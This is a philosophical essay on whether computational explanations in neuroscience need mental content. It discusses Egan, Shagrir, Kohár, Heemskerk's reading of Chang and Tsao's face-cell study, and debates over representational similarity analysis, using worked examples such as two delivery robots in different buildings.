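The philosopher Frances Egan argues that theories of this kind explain through their mathematical descriptions. In *How to think about mental content* (2014), she discusses a filter from David Marr's theory of early vision. The filter smooths the light intensities across an image and measures how sharply they change. A one-dimensional version without the smoothing adds each point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. For intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the results for the four middle points are 0, 40, −40 and 0, and the change of sign marks the edge.

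If the six numbers came from a sound instead, the results would be the same. Egan therefore calls the mathematical description "environment neutral". Marr's filter would compute the same function as part of an auditory system, or in a world where light behaved differently. Descriptions of geometry are also neutral, since 90 units can separate the same number of long lines whether pictures or sounds evoke the patterns.

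The function alone doesn't explain why an animal can see edges. Egan adds what she calls the ecological component, general facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including what its inner states reliably correlate with. On Earth, light intensity often changes sharply at the edges of objects, so computing this function helps an animal find them.

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan describes the further claim that the filter's output represents an edge as a gloss. The gloss connects the theory to the ability it is meant to explain, and lets researchers classify the filter's outputs as accurate or mistaken. But the choice of gloss depends on the researchers' purposes. For example, a frog's inner state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Researchers might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its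 survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey.

A commenter on the blog objected that theorists can't pick out the relevant correlations without already interpreting what the system does. Egan accepted that theorists start from an ability described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, but denied that the explanation has to use those terms. This seems right, since a chemist can explain why a drink tastes sweet without using the word "sweet".

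It is less clear that the mathematical description is itself independent of context. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* describes a logic gate whose effect on movement we can explain only by treating it as computing OR in one scenario and AND in another. A simple gate of this sort adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It works as an OR gate for a motor that starts when the sum reaches 1, and as an AND gate for a motor that needs a sum of 2. So which function explains the movement depends on more than the gate.

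Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists identify vehicles partly by assigning content to them, so content can't be left outside the theory. Egan could answer that knowing what neural activity correlates with is often enough, but that answer works only if researchers can decide which correlations matter without relying on content.

### One map, two buildings

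A useful test of these views is a case where the same geometry leads to success in one place and failure in another. Imagine two delivery robots that start at room A and have to visit rooms B, C and D on the same corridor. Each robot has one unit, whose activity is different for each room. The robot always goes next to the unvisited room whose activity is closest to that of its current room.

For rooms A to D, robot 1's activities are 0, 1, 3 and 7, and robot 2's are 0, 7, 1 and 3. The rooms are 0, 10, 30 and 70 metres along the corridor in building 1, and 0, 70, 10 and 30 metres along it in building 2. The table shows how far each robot drives.

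| | Building 1 | Building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 70 m | 150 m |
| Robot 2 | 130 m | 70 m |

The shortest route is 70 metres in both buildings. Each robot takes it in one building and drives about twice as far in the other, although its geometry and readout stay the same.

Kohár (2023), in *Structural Contents*, goes further than Egan as part of a book-length defence of non-representationalism. According to Mamak and Miłkowski, Kohár argues that the similarity between vehicles and their targets depends on the vehicles' structure, so the structure can explain success without appeal to the similarity.

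The robots are a counterexample if success means taking a short route. Robot 1 has the same structure in both buildings, so its structure can't explain why it succeeds in only one. Mamak and Miłkowski make the point more generally: similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on one of them alone.

Kohár could reply that a full explanation needs the robot's structure and the building's layout, but not the similarity between them. Once we know that the activities are 0, 1, 3 and 7 and the rooms are at 0, 10, 30 and 70 metres, the match is not an extra fact. This is a reasonable answer for a single robot. But the two successes in the table involve different activities and different layouts, and they have the match in common. Someone who listed the activities and layouts separately would miss why both robots do well.

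Egan's account can explain the whole table because it includes the environment. The distances among robot 1's states are proportional to the distances among the rooms in building 1, and correlate with those in building 2 at −0.49. This explains why robot 1 succeeds in building 1 and fails in building 2 without mentioning content, although it relies on second-order resemblance. If Egan is right, resemblance can explain behaviour as a fact about how well a system fits its surroundings.

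Content would add a standard of accuracy. Calling robot 1's map wrong in building 2 implies that the map is supposed to fit building 2. We could instead call it an accurate map of building 1 used in the wrong place, and the robot would still drive 150 metres.

Mamak and Miłkowski think a system can become sensitive to accuracy by checking one source of information against another. If robot 1 counted the turns of its wheels, it could detect in building 2 that B is much further from A than its map shows, and redraw the map. This doesn't refute Egan's view, because she could describe it as a comparison between two internal signals followed by an adjustment. But the adjustment brings the map into line with building 2, which is a reason to treat that building as the map's target that doesn't depend on any researcher's purposes.

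Kohár also limits mechanistic explanations to what happens inside the mechanism. Mamak and Miłkowski object that accurate perception would then have no mechanistic explanation, because it also involves an object outside the head. They add that defenders of structural representation don't think similarity alone explains success. A closer match takes more resources to maintain and may include accidental details, such as the position of every trolley in a corridor, which would make a map out of date by the next morning.

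### Two kinds of face cell

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends content by accepting Egan's two conditions for it to be part of a theory. First, scientists must distinguish states partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system itself. Second, a natural relation, not the scientist's convenience, must fix the content. Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in monkeys meets both conditions.

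Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. For the shape numbers, they marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces and calculated the main ways the landmarks' positions varied. The first of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They found that a cell's response depends on the dot product of a face's 50 numbers with that cell's own list of weights. The weights are mainly on shape for some cells and mainly on appearance for others. Using only about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could very accurately reconstruct the faces the monkeys saw.

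On Heemskerk's view, Chang and Tsao distinguish the two kinds of cell by content rather than by mathematical function or location. Both kinds compute a dot product, and both occur in both of the areas Chang and Tsao studied.

Heemskerk anticipates the reply that the weights are part of the function. If two numbers describe a face's shape and two describe its appearance, a face might be described by (1, 0.5, −1, 2). A shape cell with weights of (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) would respond with 1.1, and an appearance cell with weights of (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) would respond with 0.4. These are different functions if we count the weights. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains why the weights have these values, and that we have to mention the features of faces the cells respond to. This is true, but Egan can put those features in the ecological component.

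Heemskerk thinks the ecological component is too broad to explain behaviour. Faces usually appear with hands, so activity that correlates with faces also correlates with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. Content is narrower because it includes only what earlier stages of processing can detect and later stages can decode.

These limits also narrow down the content of the robots' states. A robot's readout depends only on which activity is closest, so its states could represent which room is nearest but not how many metres away it is. But the limits are the same in both buildings, so they don't determine which building the states are about.

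Heemskerk also imagines that all faces become flat and featureless but give off distinctive sounds, which the former shape cells now pick up. If the monkeys can't recognise faces by sound, the change of content has destroyed an ability. If they can, they must be doing it differently, with different weights. Heemskerk counts both outcomes as changes to the system itself. Egan would presumably reply that the system still computes a dot product when its inputs are sounds.

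The disagreement is largely about what needs explaining. We can explain how the cells transform numbers without considering where the numbers come from, but we can't explain how monkeys recognise faces that way. Heemskerk therefore recommends looking for content in studies of abilities that involve the outside world, and in studies with a hypothesis about what the brain itself can decode. Chang and Tsao have such a hypothesis, but they mostly tested what they could decode themselves.

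### Which geometry does the explaining?

Anyone who explains behaviour by geometry has to specify which geometry. Grujičić argues that RSA doesn't settle this when researchers use it to claim that an image classifier explains how the brain recognises objects. Such an explanation has to pair the parts of the network that produce its behaviour with the corresponding parts of the brain. Correlation distance ignores a region's overall level of activity, which Euclidean distance takes into account, so the choice of measure changes which properties of the activity count as the vehicle and what is paired between the network and the brain.

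The choice of distance measure can affect which theory the data support. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned people while they looked at faces from five angles, ranging from one profile to the other. One theory was that cells in a face-responsive region each prefer a single angle. The other was that they respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The first theory fitted the region's RDM better when the researchers used correlation distance, but they couldn't tell the theories apart when they used Euclidean distance.

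Grujičić concludes that current networks don't even explain how the brain might recognise objects, because they leave open whether the overall level of activity matters. In an older model by Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, by contrast, cells that respond to one view of an object feed into cells that respond to it from any angle, so a match with the brain would support a specific hypothesis.

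This conclusion seems too strong. Researchers can't use RSA to tell whether the overall level of activity matters in a network, but they can double a layer's activity and see whether the network's answers change. They would then have a definite hypothesis to test in the brain. Grujičić agrees that intervening is the best test, and suggests an easier first step. Researchers could give many networks unusual images, such as silhouettes, to see which measure of geometry best predicts which networks make similar errors.

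### When is abstraction justified?

Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, is more optimistic about RSA. Kieval calls a regularity a causal pattern if it allows useful predictions and would survive small changes in the underlying details. For example, when two chess programs play each other, someone who knew their code and every pixel on the screen could calculate the next position, but it is much easier to think in terms of knights and rooks, and the predictions are almost as good. On this view, leaving out details in RSA is justified if it brings out a causal pattern that the model and the brain share. Researchers can then change the model and draw conclusions about the brain, even if they don't know exactly what either one represents.

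The results can depend on which data researchers leave out. In the well-known comparison of human and monkey cortex, the researchers selected the human voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. As the researchers included more voxels, the categories became less distinct, and with 10,000 voxels the division between faces and bodies almost disappeared. Kieval accepts such choices if there are good empirical and theoretical reasons for them, but warns that they can bias the results towards a favoured hypothesis.

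Grujičić objects that a match between RDMs doesn't show that a network and a brain share a causal pattern. Image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, yet their geometries can still match that of the human inferotemporal cortex. Kieval's definition requires a causal pattern to survive changes, which suggests a test. Researchers can alter the stimuli, for instance by showing a teapot with zebra stripes. If the network's response becomes more like its response to zebras while the brain's stays close to its response to teapots, the two don't share a causal pattern, even though their geometries matched on ordinary photographs. If both responses stay close to those for teapots, the network is a better guide to how the brain region will respond to other altered objects, whether or not the network's states represent shape.
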